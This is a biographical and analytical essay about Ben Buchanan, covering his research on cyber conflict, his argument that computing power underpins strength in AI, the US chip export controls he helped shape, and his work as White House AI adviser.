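# Ben Buchanan: from King's College London to White House AI adviser

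## King's College London and Harvard: the study of cyber conflict

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cyber conflict and artificial intelligence (AI) who advised President Joe Biden's White House on AI. He earned a doctorate at King's College London, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard University from about 2016 to 2018. He joined the faculty of Georgetown University in autumn 2018 and directed the CyberAI Project at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre founded in 2019. He worked in the White House from 2021 to January 2025, first as director for technology and national security on the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and from June 2023 as Special Adviser for AI. He now teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. Short biographies tend not to show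 when he held each White House post. The Berkman Klein Center's page *Ben Buchanan* gives one span, 2021 to 2025, and mentions only the adviser's title, while the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Ben Buchanan* lists both posts without dates.

### From Georgetown to war studies

Buchanan took two degrees at Georgetown, the first in 2011 and a master's in 2013, according to The Hoya, the university's student newspaper. He had studied Arabic for three years and considered specialising in the Middle East. He told McGee (2018), in *The Intersection of New Technology and International Security*, that he changed his mind because of an internship at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and work for the New York City Police Department, which was bringing new technology into counterterrorism. In November 2012 he won a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for up to 40 Americans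 a year to do postgraduate study in Britain. Without it, he told McGee, he would never have taken a doctorate or become an academic.

He chose the Department of War Studies at King's College London, where Thomas Rid supervised him. Rid was already known for a 2012 article, "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", and belonged to a group of sceptics who saw most state hacking as a new form of espionage and covert action. Scholars of war ask questions about hacking that a computer scientist may have no reason to ask, such as what the intruder wanted, how the other side will read the act, and how much proof a government needs before it responds. They also have a vocabulary for these questions, since military writers have long distinguished the tactics of a single engagement from the conduct of a campaign and the political purpose of a war.

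In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) applied that vocabulary to the problem of identifying who is behind an intrusion. The article appeared online in December 2014 and in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2015. It treated attribution as a matter of degree, with three layers, whereas most writers at the time treated it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. At the technical layer, analysts work out how the intruders got in, from the code and other traces they left. At the operational layer, analysts reconstruct the design of the whole attack and profile the attacker, testing rival hypotheses against technical and other intelligence. At the strategic layer, officials judge who is responsible, why they did it and what response it deserves. Certainty tends to fall from the technical layer to the strategic, because forensic traces can show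 which mechanism the intruders used but can only hint at a motive. Effort also varies, and a company or agency may never investigate a breach that did no visible harm. The article's central claim is therefore that "attribution is what states make of it". Rid and Buchanan also mapped the questions investigators should ask, in what they called the Q Model. They launched the paper in London in February 2015, and a body affiliated with the Chinese government later translated it.

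A government can therefore know who has broken into its networks and still have to guess why. Buchanan's first book examines the consequences of that uncertainty.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure. Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) recount in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6*, a set of reviews of Buchanan's book with his reply, that John Herz developed the idea in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Jervis thought the dilemma was "doubly dangerous" when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The usual example is Europe in 1914, when governments believed that whoever struck first would win.

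In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Buchanan argued that the same logic applies unusually strongly to hacking between states. He had started the work as a doctoral student and continued it at Harvard, drawing on security companies' forensic reports and on the secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked in 2013. The dilemma is that states break into foreign networks partly for defence, but the victim cannot tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for attack. In a summary of the book for the Council on Foreign Relations, Buchanan based the argument on three premises.

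The first concerns attack. Unlike a missile, which can be stored until it is needed, code to disable a particular power grid or air-defence system has to be written for the exact machines and software the target uses. Attackers have to get into the network, study it, write the code and sometimes rehearse on a replica. This takes time, and the result does not transfer easily to another target. So a government that wants the option of attack has a reason to intrude in peacetime, even if it wants the option only as a deterrent or for a crisis it hopes to avoid.

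The second premise concerns defence. Hacking is much easier to stop when the defender knows what is coming, and one way to find out is to watch the other side's hackers at work on their own machines. The Snowden documents describe a case in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, got into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. The NSA collected data on past victims, future targets, the operators and their tools.

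The third premise is that any intrusion into an important network threatens its owner, whatever the intruder intended. The attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires, so access gained for watching can also be used for destruction. The victim's leaders have to guess the intruder's intent, and will probably judge it by how far they trust the intruder, how vital the network is and how much they fear hacking in general. If they mistake a defensive intrusion for the start of an attack, they may escalate or strike first, even though neither state wished the other harm.

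One of the book's cases, an American operation against Iran called Nitro Zeus, shows how this could happen. Kello (2017) describes it in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of the book. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, American hackers searched Iran's most important systems for "zero-days", flaws that the makers of the software do not yet know about. They went after the nuclear facility at Fordo, where Washington suspected Iran of enriching uranium to weapons grade, and also penetrated financial, transport and air-defence systems. The United States was pursuing a diplomatic settlement at the time and wanted an attack ready in case the talks failed. Washington saw this as contingency planning, but an Iranian engineer who found the code in an air-defence network could not have confirmed that. After Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the engineer would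 also have had little reason to assume it. Nitro Zeus is good evidence for the first premise but weaker evidence for the escalation that Buchanan feared, since Iran and the major powers reached a nuclear agreement in 2015 and the attack never came.

Buchanan examined four conditions that other scholars had suggested might soften a security dilemma. Geography or technology may favour the defender, states may be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, they may signal peaceful intentions through arms control or restraint, and democracies may trust each other because they are open. He found that none of these helped much with hacking. Arms control, for instance, depends on verification, and inspectors cannot count code as they count missiles. He added two difficulties of his own. States know that their rivals have hacking tools but not what the tools can do, which may be more frightening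 than full knowledge or none. Governments have also never agreed on what counts as normal behaviour in each other's networks, so they have no baseline for judging a new intrusion.

He still placed himself among the "mitigators", who think that states can reduce the dilemma without escaping it. He wanted governments to improve basic defences, which would stop many intrusions outright. He wanted the most capable states to build trust in pairs and to send signals that required a sacrifice, such as backing stronger encryption or disclosing zero-days they could have kept for their own use.

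### What the reviewers disputed

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, accepted the first two premises but disputed the third. In the roundtable of Nye and colleagues, he cited war games that Jacquelyn Schneider had run with American officials and military personnel. Players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they thought them too provocative, and later because they thought them less effective than ordinary force. Real governments had been similarly cautious after disruptive attacks, doing nothing, imposing sanctions or responding in secret. Lindsay also saw a reason for restraint in the mechanics of intrusion, which Buchanan described well. Intruders who use their access to destroy something usually lose that access, and with it a source of intelligence that took years to build. On this view, constant mutual spying may even reduce the risk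 of war by giving rivals another way to compete.

Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a military strike, and called the evidence mixed. He based his reply on two episodes from the late 1990s. In 1998, senior American officials thought a series of intrusions into military systems, later known as Solar Sunrise, might be the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old, who did it for fun. In the second, Moonlight Maze, Russian spies copied material from unclassified American networks, and the deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. Buchanan worried that officials would make such a mistake during a crisis already under way, when they would be less inclined to wait for the facts.

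The two episodes show that officials can badly misread an intrusion, but they don't show a spiral between states, because no state was behind Solar Sunrise and neither episode ended in fighting. The record up to 2018 therefore supported the theory's claims about fear much better than its claims about escalation, and the book's warning depended on a crisis that had not happened.

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University thought the book too readily accepted that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, even though it described at length how hard their work is. In her view, the balance depends on which two adversaries are compared and how well each runs its systems. Buchanan answered that he agreed and had never meant to claim a general advantage for attackers. He said a security dilemma depends on whether leaders believe attackers have the advantage, and he had quoted Obama, American generals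 and Chinese military doctrine to show that they did. His book may have been less clear on this than he thought, since Kello also took him to accept that attackers have a notable advantage. Buchanan's answer preserves the logic of his argument, but Slayton had also pointed out that military officials who stress the strength of offence are often asking for money and authority to conduct it. If she is right, some of the fear comes from domestic politics, and trust between governments would do little to remove that part.

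Kello and another reviewer, Nina Kollars, objected that the book left out everyone except states. Kollars's example was the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and video recorders that cut off thousands of companies' online services in October 2016. The journalist Brian Krebs traced it to a feud among businesses serving players of the video game Minecraft. Buchanan welcomed research on such groups but doubted that they could match a state. He replied that only a government could call on secret arrangements with telephone companies, or do what China did in 2015, when it used its national internet filter to attack the software site GitHub.

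### The Belfer Center and the turn to AI

When the book appeared in February 2017, Buchanan was a postdoctoral fellow at the Cyber Security Project of the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, part of the Harvard Kennedy School. There he wrote about deterrence, cryptography, election security and the spread of malicious code. In "The Life Cycles of Cyber Threats" (2016), he argued that powerful hacking tools often pass from states to individuals and seldom from individuals to states. He also co-wrote a paper on Russia for the incoming US administration. According to the summary on the Carnegie Endowment's page *Ben Buchanan*, Russian operations served both to collect information and to prepare attacks on future targets, which fits the first premise of the book. The Senate Judiciary Committee called him to testify on Russian hacking, which he told McGee he had not expected as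 a postdoctoral fellow.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan dated his interest in AI to 2014 or 2015 and said he had simply found it intriguing. He saw cyber operations as a "cat-and-mouse game between offense and defense" that was worth studying but limited. He thought AI raised questions about intelligence and what it is to be human, and he expected it to have wider effects. He was recalling this about ten years later, when his interest in AI had proved well placed, but he did not claim to have foreseen where the technology would go. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who met him at the Belfer Center, recalled in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that Buchanan was working on AI there in about 2016, before most of the policy world took notice.

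The main product of that work was *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (Buchanan and Miller, 2017), a primer for officials that Buchanan wrote with Taylor Miller, a medical student. They aimed to show that people without technical training could understand machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data, and that policymakers needed to. They began with the spam filter. A traditional filter blocks messages that contain a listed phrase, so a spammer can evade it by changing a word. A machine learning program studies thousands of messages that people have labelled and learns which features distinguish spam. Buchanan and Miller then discussed war, healthcare and policing, and the ways such systems fail. One program, for example, had learned to tell huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. A British medical school had trained its admissions software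 on the past decisions of a biased board, and the software continued to reject qualified women and minority applicants.

Buchanan and Miller made seven recommendations. The first was that governments should find out how much the systems already in use were reinforcing bias. They also wanted officials to study the ethics of future uses, especially in war, before adopting them. Other recommendations were to encourage data sharing and to fund education and research into privacy and security. They did not call for regulation of machine learning programs. Two of the people they thanked for comments, Tarun Chhabra and Teddy Collins, later worked with Buchanan on AI in the White House.

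The primer does not contain the word "transformer", as Buchanan remarked to Allen in 2024. The transformer is the design behind today's large language models, and Google researchers published it the same month as the primer. The primer's emphasis on data also dates it. Buchanan and Miller described machine learning as a mixture of algorithms, computers and data, and considered data the most important. They relied on a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, in which the amount of training data affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

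Buchanan made the same argument before a House Oversight subcommittee in April 2018. In his *Prepared Testimony*, he said modern AI rests on data, computing power and learning algorithms, and that for many policy purposes data was the most vital of the three to understand. Much of his statement dealt with the harm that collecting data can cause through breaches and misuse of personal information. He also spoke briefly about AI safety, the work of making sure systems do what their designers intend, which he called "too frequently neglected". That autumn he began teaching at Georgetown, where he kept the three-part description but came to rank computing power first.

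## Georgetown: computing power as the basis of strength in AI

Buchanan joined the Security Studies Program of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, where he had taken his master's degree. *SFS Welcomes New Faculty To Georgetown Community* (Houston and Fontaine, 2018) gave his title as Assistant Professor of Teaching and Director of External Education and Outreach. In his first term he taught a course on the theory and practice of security. He told McGee that he would add a class on cyber operations and another on AI the following term.

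CSET opened at Georgetown in January 2019 with a five-year grant of $55 million. The Open Philanthropy Project had recommended the grant, according to the foundation Good Ventures. Buchanan became CSET's senior faculty fellow. On 21 November 2019 CSET announced that he would lead a new Cybersecurity and AI Project, or CyberAI, with $2 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The project started in January 2020. Buchanan wanted to know how automation would change the speed of cyber operations, the power of attacks, the quality of defences and the risk of accidents. He also planned to study how attackers could fool machine learning systems, a subject on which his colleague Andrew Lohn wrote a primer.

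In May 2020 Buchanan published a research agenda for the project. He proposed to examine what machine learning could add to each step of the "kill chain", the sequence hackers follow to reach their goal. He and four colleagues did so that November in CSET's *Automating Cyber Attacks*. They expected machine learning to help attackers write deceptive emails to chosen victims, find software flaws, deliver malicious code and evade defences, but thought attackers would adopt it less than many experts predicted. Their caution suited the systems of 2020 but was soon outdated. By late 2025 Buchanan was discussing with ChinaTalk how AI automates the discovery of zero-days. John Bansemer, one of the four, later took over as director, and Hewlett raised its support to $5 million, according to CSET.

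### Hacking as a way to shape

In his second book, *The Hacker and the State* (2020), Buchanan moved from the dangers of hacking to its uses. Scholars of the Cold War had concentrated on signalling, in which a state shows resolve or threatens harm to change its rival's decisions. Buchanan thought hacking was poor for signalling, because hackers often need secrecy and their operations are hard to interpret. He thought it was excellent for what he called shaping, the slow pursuit of advantage through spying, sabotage and disruption. In an interview with Kuo (2020), he compared signalling to trying to change how the other side plays its hand in poker, and shaping to "stacking the deck or stealing cards".

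In a review of *The Hacker and the State*, Calcara (2020) described how Buchanan compared the attack on Aramco, the Saudi oil company, with Stuxnet. The Iranian hackers who attacked Aramco wanted the Saudis to know they had been there. They caused great economic damage, but Saudi Arabia did not change its behaviour towards Iran. The makers of Stuxnet, reportedly the United States and Israel, worked in secret and achieved their aim through the damage itself. The comparison is a little uneven, since the Iranians were trying to change a government's mind and the makers of Stuxnet only had to break machines.

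Calcara found the book particularly convincing on the "home field advantage" of American spies. Many of the cables, hubs and companies that carry the world's data are American, which gives US agencies access that China cannot match. He wished Buchanan had connected this to research on "weaponised interdependence", in which a state exploits its control of something other states depend on. Buchanan's work on AI that same year described this kind of dependence on chips.

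### The AI triad and the scaling laws

Buchanan opened *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, his August 2020 paper for CSET, by summing up modern AI for officials in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data are the examples a system learns from. Algorithms are the procedures it uses to learn, usually by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until its output fits the examples. Computing power is the processing capacity needed to make those adjustments.

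His example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had unveiled that year. The company's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters to predict the next word in a sentence, then ran it on powerful computers for days. In one test, 88 per cent of readers thought a human had written some of its text.

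Computer scientists had long used this three-part division, as Buchanan acknowledged. It is useful to governments because each part suggests a different policy. A state that considers data the main constraint will try to collect and share more of it, one that wants better algorithms will recruit researchers, and one that cares most about computing power will focus on its supply of chips. Buchanan had told Congress in 2018 that data was the most vital of the three. He told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of the importance of computing power between 2018 and 2020, as evidence for scaling laws emerged.

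Scaling laws are empirical formulas that predict how much AI models improve as computing power, data and model size grow. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. When they enlarged the model and its data in suitable proportion, the loss fell roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

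The returns on each extra chip are poor but steady, so a company could estimate how well a larger model would predict before paying for it. Because the curve measures only prediction, it cannot show what a model with a given loss will be able to do. For Buchanan, GPT-3 supplied evidence of that a few months later.

Later work found that data mattered more than Kaplan and his colleagues had thought. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a model with 70 billion parameters could beat one with 280 billion on the same computing budget if it learned from over four times as much text. A developer short of either text or chips will therefore fall behind. But a foreign government can withhold chips more easily than text, and Buchanan's argument about strategy depends on that difference.

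### From computing power to chips

In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a Foreign Affairs article from the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued that computing power is the basis of strength in AI. He began with the claim that it drives progress in the field. OpenAI estimated that the computing power behind leading AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law, by which chips double in power every two years, explains only an eightfold increase over six years. Developers got the rest by running many more chips at once and by using chips designed for machine learning, both of which were expensive.

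Buchanan then described who makes the chips. A new factory could cost more than $20 billion, and a single machine for it more than $100 million. American companies dominated the market for chip-design software, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported 84 per cent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China, so Chinese companies supplied about 8 per cent of the total.

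Buchanan concluded that the United States and its allies could slow China's progress in AI by withholding chips or the machines that make them. He preferred withholding the machines, which he thought China was less likely to develop on its own. He warned that cutting off chips might help Chinese chipmakers in the long run by removing their Western competitors. He also wanted governments to support their own chip industries and to give academic researchers access to computing power, since few if any could have afforded to train GPT-3.

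The proposal resembles the shaping Buchanan described in his second book, because it would change what China could do whether or not China heeded a threat. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he was among the officials behind the chip export controls of October 2022, which put the argument into practice.

### How the argument has held up

Developers have continued to need more chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of them, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and experts think a leading model could require millions by 2030. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official under Biden, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies had roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent.

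This sevenfold advantage has produced a fairly short lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, and attributed the Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power to a lack of capital as well as to export controls. Under the 2020 scaling law, if each country used all its computing power on a single model, which neither does, a sevenfold advantage would reduce the loss by only about 9 per cent. This may be one reason the lead is not longer. CNAS (2025), a Washington research centre, expected the gap to widen as the controls took effect, but a lag of several months is not clear evidence that it has.

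Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 chips. It reported a cost of about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. But DeepSeek still depended on foreign chips. It used Nvidia H800s, an American design that Nvidia had adapted for sale to China under the export controls. Its American rivals could also copy its published methods and apply them to many more chips.

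Efficiency gains make it even harder to keep a particular capability out of China's reach. As algorithms improve, a given level of performance requires less computing power, so a country with fewer chips still reaches it, but later. Buchanan's claim for the policy has become modest. He told ChinaTalk that the best defence of a lead in computing power is that "it buys us time", and that a country gets no credit for the lead if it wastes that time.

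He also told ChinaTalk that the competition has three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them in national security. Computing power helps most with the first. In 2020 he had treated AI competition as a single contest. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) found that China had since concentrated on the second part, largely because of the export controls. It was spreading cheap "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and their performance came close to that of the best available. A shortage of chips may therefore have pushed China towards a strategy that can succeed with fewer of them.

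Buchanan had foreseen the objection that export controls would encourage Chinese substitutes, and the evidence on it is mixed. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reported that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, even as overall investment in chips dipped. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, has been taking business from American suppliers, according to Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages*. But Chinese companies still could not build the extremely precise machines needed to make the most advanced chips, which supports Buchanan's preference for withholding machines. Beijing had already set up a national chip fund in 2014 and aimed to meet 80 per cent of the country's chip demand by 2030, so the controls can at most have sped up an existing plan.

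His argument was weaker on the allies. Gradient Flow noted that Chinese buyers imported $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, two-thirds of it from Japan and the Netherlands. They were stockpiling before further restrictions arrived. Even if three friendly countries control a market, the United States can use their position against China only if all three act together and early. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, argued in his June 2026 testimony, *AI American Dream*, that the American advantage "is not self-executing" and would last only if US and allied policy preserved it.

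### Testing GPT-3 for disinformation

GPT-3 had persuaded Buchanan that computing power mattered, and he also studied how people might misuse it. OpenAI gave him and his colleagues free access before it opened the system to the public, and they reported their results in May 2021 in CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They tried GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns:

- writing many short messages on one theme, such as denial of climate change;
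- developing a longer story from a headline;
- rewriting a news article to suit a different point of view;
- inventing material for a conspiracy theory in the style of QAnon;
- writing messages to divide people by race or religion;
- changing people's minds on a political question.

GPT-3 did best at the short messages, which needed little human help. For the divisive messages and political persuasion, the researchers wrote the prompts and chose from the system's output. In this way they could produce credible messages for particular groups in minutes, though GPT-3 often used stereotypes and racist language.

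They then surveyed 1,171 Americans. Dunhill (2021) reports in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* that people found GPT-3's statements at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the time when they matched their own views. The researchers also showed some respondents five short messages against sanctions on China, which GPT-3 had written and humans had selected. The share opposed to sanctions doubled. The survey did not measure how long the change lasted.

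Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) described a test in which American respondents read either articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns or articles GPT-3 wrote on the same six topics. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive.

Hundreds of people had worked on Russia's campaign during the 2016 US election. Buchanan and his colleagues expected GPT-3 to let such people produce far more, but not to replace them. Because readers could hardly tell GPT-3's writing from a human's, the researchers advised companies and governments to focus more on the fake accounts that spread the messages than on who or what had written them.

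### The New Fire

Buchanan wrote his third book, *The New Fire* (2022), with Andrew Imbrie, a colleague at CSET. They compared AI to fire and called data, algorithms and computing power its three sparks. They also sorted the people who argue about AI into three camps. "Evangelists" expect it to advance science and benefit humanity. "Warriors" want their countries to use it against rivals. "Cassandras", named after the mythical Greek prophet whose warnings nobody believed, fear the harm it will do.

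Buchanan and Imbrie drew on each camp to make a case for democracies. They accepted that AI could give autocrats tighter control at home and new advantages in war, and that ethical limits and disagreements among allies might slow democracies down. But they argued that this did not settle the outcome, and that democracies could use AI effectively while keeping to their values. The United States and other democracies dominated the chip market, which was good evidence that democracies could compete but did not show how they would use AI. The warriors and the Cassandras disagree most about that use, because the warriors want armies and spy agencies to adopt AI quickly and the Cassandras doubt that it is safe to rely on.

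## The White House, 2021 to 2025: chip controls and the case that safety helps speed

Besides his posts at the NSC and as Special Adviser for AI, Buchanan was also Assistant Director for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence at OSTP in the Biden White House. The titles overlapped, as OSTP (2023) still listed him as an assistant director on 2 October 2023, four months after he became Special Adviser. As Special Adviser, he worked with the office of Chief of Staff Jeff Zients and coordinated the administration's actions on AI.

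### The powers of an adviser

A Special Adviser can bring people together, draft documents for the president to sign, and press agencies to carry them out, but runs no department and cannot issue rules or fine a company.

Buchanan gave an example of the first in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview*, a podcast from June 2024. The heads of leading AI companies came to the White House in May 2023 to discuss safety commitments. In July their companies committed to have their systems independently tested before release and to publish reports on the results. By mid-2024, Buchanan said, 15 American companies had made such commitments. He pointed to the long reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had since published. The commitments were voluntary, however, and the government could not punish a company for breaking them.

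In September 2024 Zients, the chief of staff, also joined the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council in meeting AI companies, chipmakers, data-centre builders and utilities to find out what was delaying new power supplies. The White House then pressed for faster permits. Buchanan told CSIS that the government moves much faster when the chief of staff cares about something. Buchanan also helped run a drive to hire technical staff. In June 2024 he expected it to bring in thousands of people by the end of that year or the next. In late 2025 he said it had probably brought in more than a thousand during 2023 and 2024.

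Buchanan had less power over AI companies. He told Washington AI Network that the administration could not make them disclose their training data to the public or label what their systems produced, because Congress had not given it the authority. The Commerce Department kept its investigations of particular companies away from the White House. Even inside the government, he found that a good argument was not enough. In one meeting a colleague addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and said that he had worked out the theory but that they were doing practice. He told ChinaTalk that he owed his promotions less to deep technical knowledge than to his ability to explain AI to people such as the president, who had many other things to manage.

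In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines hacked and defended software without human help. The machines could compete with each other but were far behind the best people. Buchanan says that in 2023, drawing on his earlier work on hacking, he pushed for a new contest for systems based on machine learning. DARPA ran it in 2024 and 2025 as the AI Cyber Challenge. He thought the results showed that such systems could help find software flaws, which either attackers or defenders could use.

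Buchanan claims a share of the credit for the chip export controls. He claims none for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and praises two colleagues, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, for their work on it. He says that Alondra Nelson and her team at OSTP led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of October 2022 on how automated systems should treat people.

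### How the controls came about

Buchanan had argued in print for using chips against China before he entered the government. Several others who arrived in 2021 agreed, including Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Senior officials were busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and later Ukraine, and few thought much about AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, nevertheless gave the group "a lot of rope", as Buchanan told ChinaTalk. Getting the other agencies to agree took until 2022. Buchanan found the process slow but thought it fair that a proposal to cut China off from such an important technology faced hard questions.

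In September 2022 Sullivan said in a speech that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in a few fields, including computing. The chip controls followed on 7 October. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, justified them by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, improve military planning and watch its own citizens. It mentioned AI mainly as a means to these ends.

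Gregory Allen of CSIS asked Buchanan in December 2024 whether the group had really been thinking of frontier AI. Buchanan would not speak for his colleagues. He said he had long been convinced that computing power mattered for frontier AI. He added that the military facts were enough to justify the policy either way. Allen thought stating the larger argument openly might have made it easier to win over allies. Buchanan replied that he would not look for such an explanation in a dense regulation, and that allies had probably paid more attention to Sullivan's speech.

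### The A800 and the gap in the first rule

The first rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The Bureau calculated the score by multiplying the number of bits in each operation by how many trillion operations the chip could perform in a second.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 16 × 312, or 4,992. It also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both tests for control. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to sell it to China, and the Bureau would normally refuse one.

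About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip called the A800. Euronews (2022) reported that a Chinese distributor listed its transfer rate as 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had not changed the processing power, so the A800 still scored 4,992, but the rule did not cover it because its connection was slower. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so a slower connection makes training less efficient but does not prevent it. Nvidia said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

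The Bureau closed the gap in October 2023. The new rule dropped the transfer rate, according to National Law Review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied the strictest controls to any data-centre chip with a score of at least 4,800, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This test covers small chips that have as much power for their size as large ones. Without it, a buyer could combine a greater number of small chips instead. The A800 met both thresholds, since its score was above 4,800 and its area of 826 square millimetres gave it a density of about 6.0.

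The Bureau also let companies sell some weaker chips to China if they gave notice and the government did not object within 25 days. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A800 and its newer counterpart, the H800, and applied to exports to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The rule was supposed to take effect after 30 days, but Fortune (2023) reported that the government told Nvidia to comply at once.

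Chinese companies had therefore been able to buy these chips legally for about a year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The Bureau acknowledged in 2023 that chips below the original limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. This reason was closer to Buchanan's own than the previous year's emphasis on weapons design.

### Buchanan's regrets and his replies to critics

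Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used performance density from the start and acted earlier against high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. The Bureau did not restrict its sale to China until December 2024, in a rule Buchanan says he did not work on.

His third regret concerned chipmaking equipment. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. The administration used this power for chips, but negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments over equipment. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, told Buchanan that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began, and that the government might restrict one Chinese factory while leaving another across the street free to buy. Buchanan said a more aggressive approach would have been to use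 the rule to impose an almost complete ban.

A year earlier he had judged the negotiations more warmly, telling CSIS that his colleagues would be proud of how the Netherlands and Japan had joined the controls, though he took no personal credit. The two views are compatible, because allies can join a policy too late. But the equipment sales are a serious failure by Buchanan's own standard, since in 2020 he had thought it more important to withhold the machines than the chips.

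In comments on the 2022 rule, companies also complained that it was too complex for most exporters to follow. A member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Some commenters wanted a longer delay before such rules took effect. The Bureau answered that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment it was trying to deny them.

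Nvidia opposed the controls, as Buchanan acknowledged to ChinaTalk. He regarded some lobbying as a legitimate part of democracy but thought it could also damage national security. He said that, on the whole, the facts had won and lobbying had not overcome growing bipartisan agreement. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip far above the 2023 limits, to approved customers in China, which weakens Buchanan's claim.

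The objection Buchanan took most seriously was that the government could not enforce the controls. The Bureau was short of money, and buyers could hide behind subsidiaries. When Washington AI Network asked him whether he knew where all the advanced chips were, he said no. Allen later raised reports of large-scale smuggling and of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making AI chips that reached Huawei. Buchanan quoted his Commerce colleagues' saying that "you don't dam half a river" and agreed that weak enforcement would threaten the logic of the whole policy. He said the government should build the capacity it lacked. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't show that the controls were adequately enforced while he was in office.

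The controls also caused diplomatic friction of the kind Buchanan had studied in his first book. Washington described them as protection against China's military, and Xi Jinping complained about them to Biden. In May 2024 Buchanan took part in talks with Chinese officials in Geneva about the risks of AI, and he called the talks candid and constructive. The administration did not offer to relax the controls.

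The chip controls remain in force in late 2026, and the government has extended them to rented computing power. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

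### The executive order and the Safety Institute

At home, the administration also used computing power to decide which AI systems needed the most attention. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Before training begins, a company knows how much computing power it plans to use but may not know what the finished model can do.

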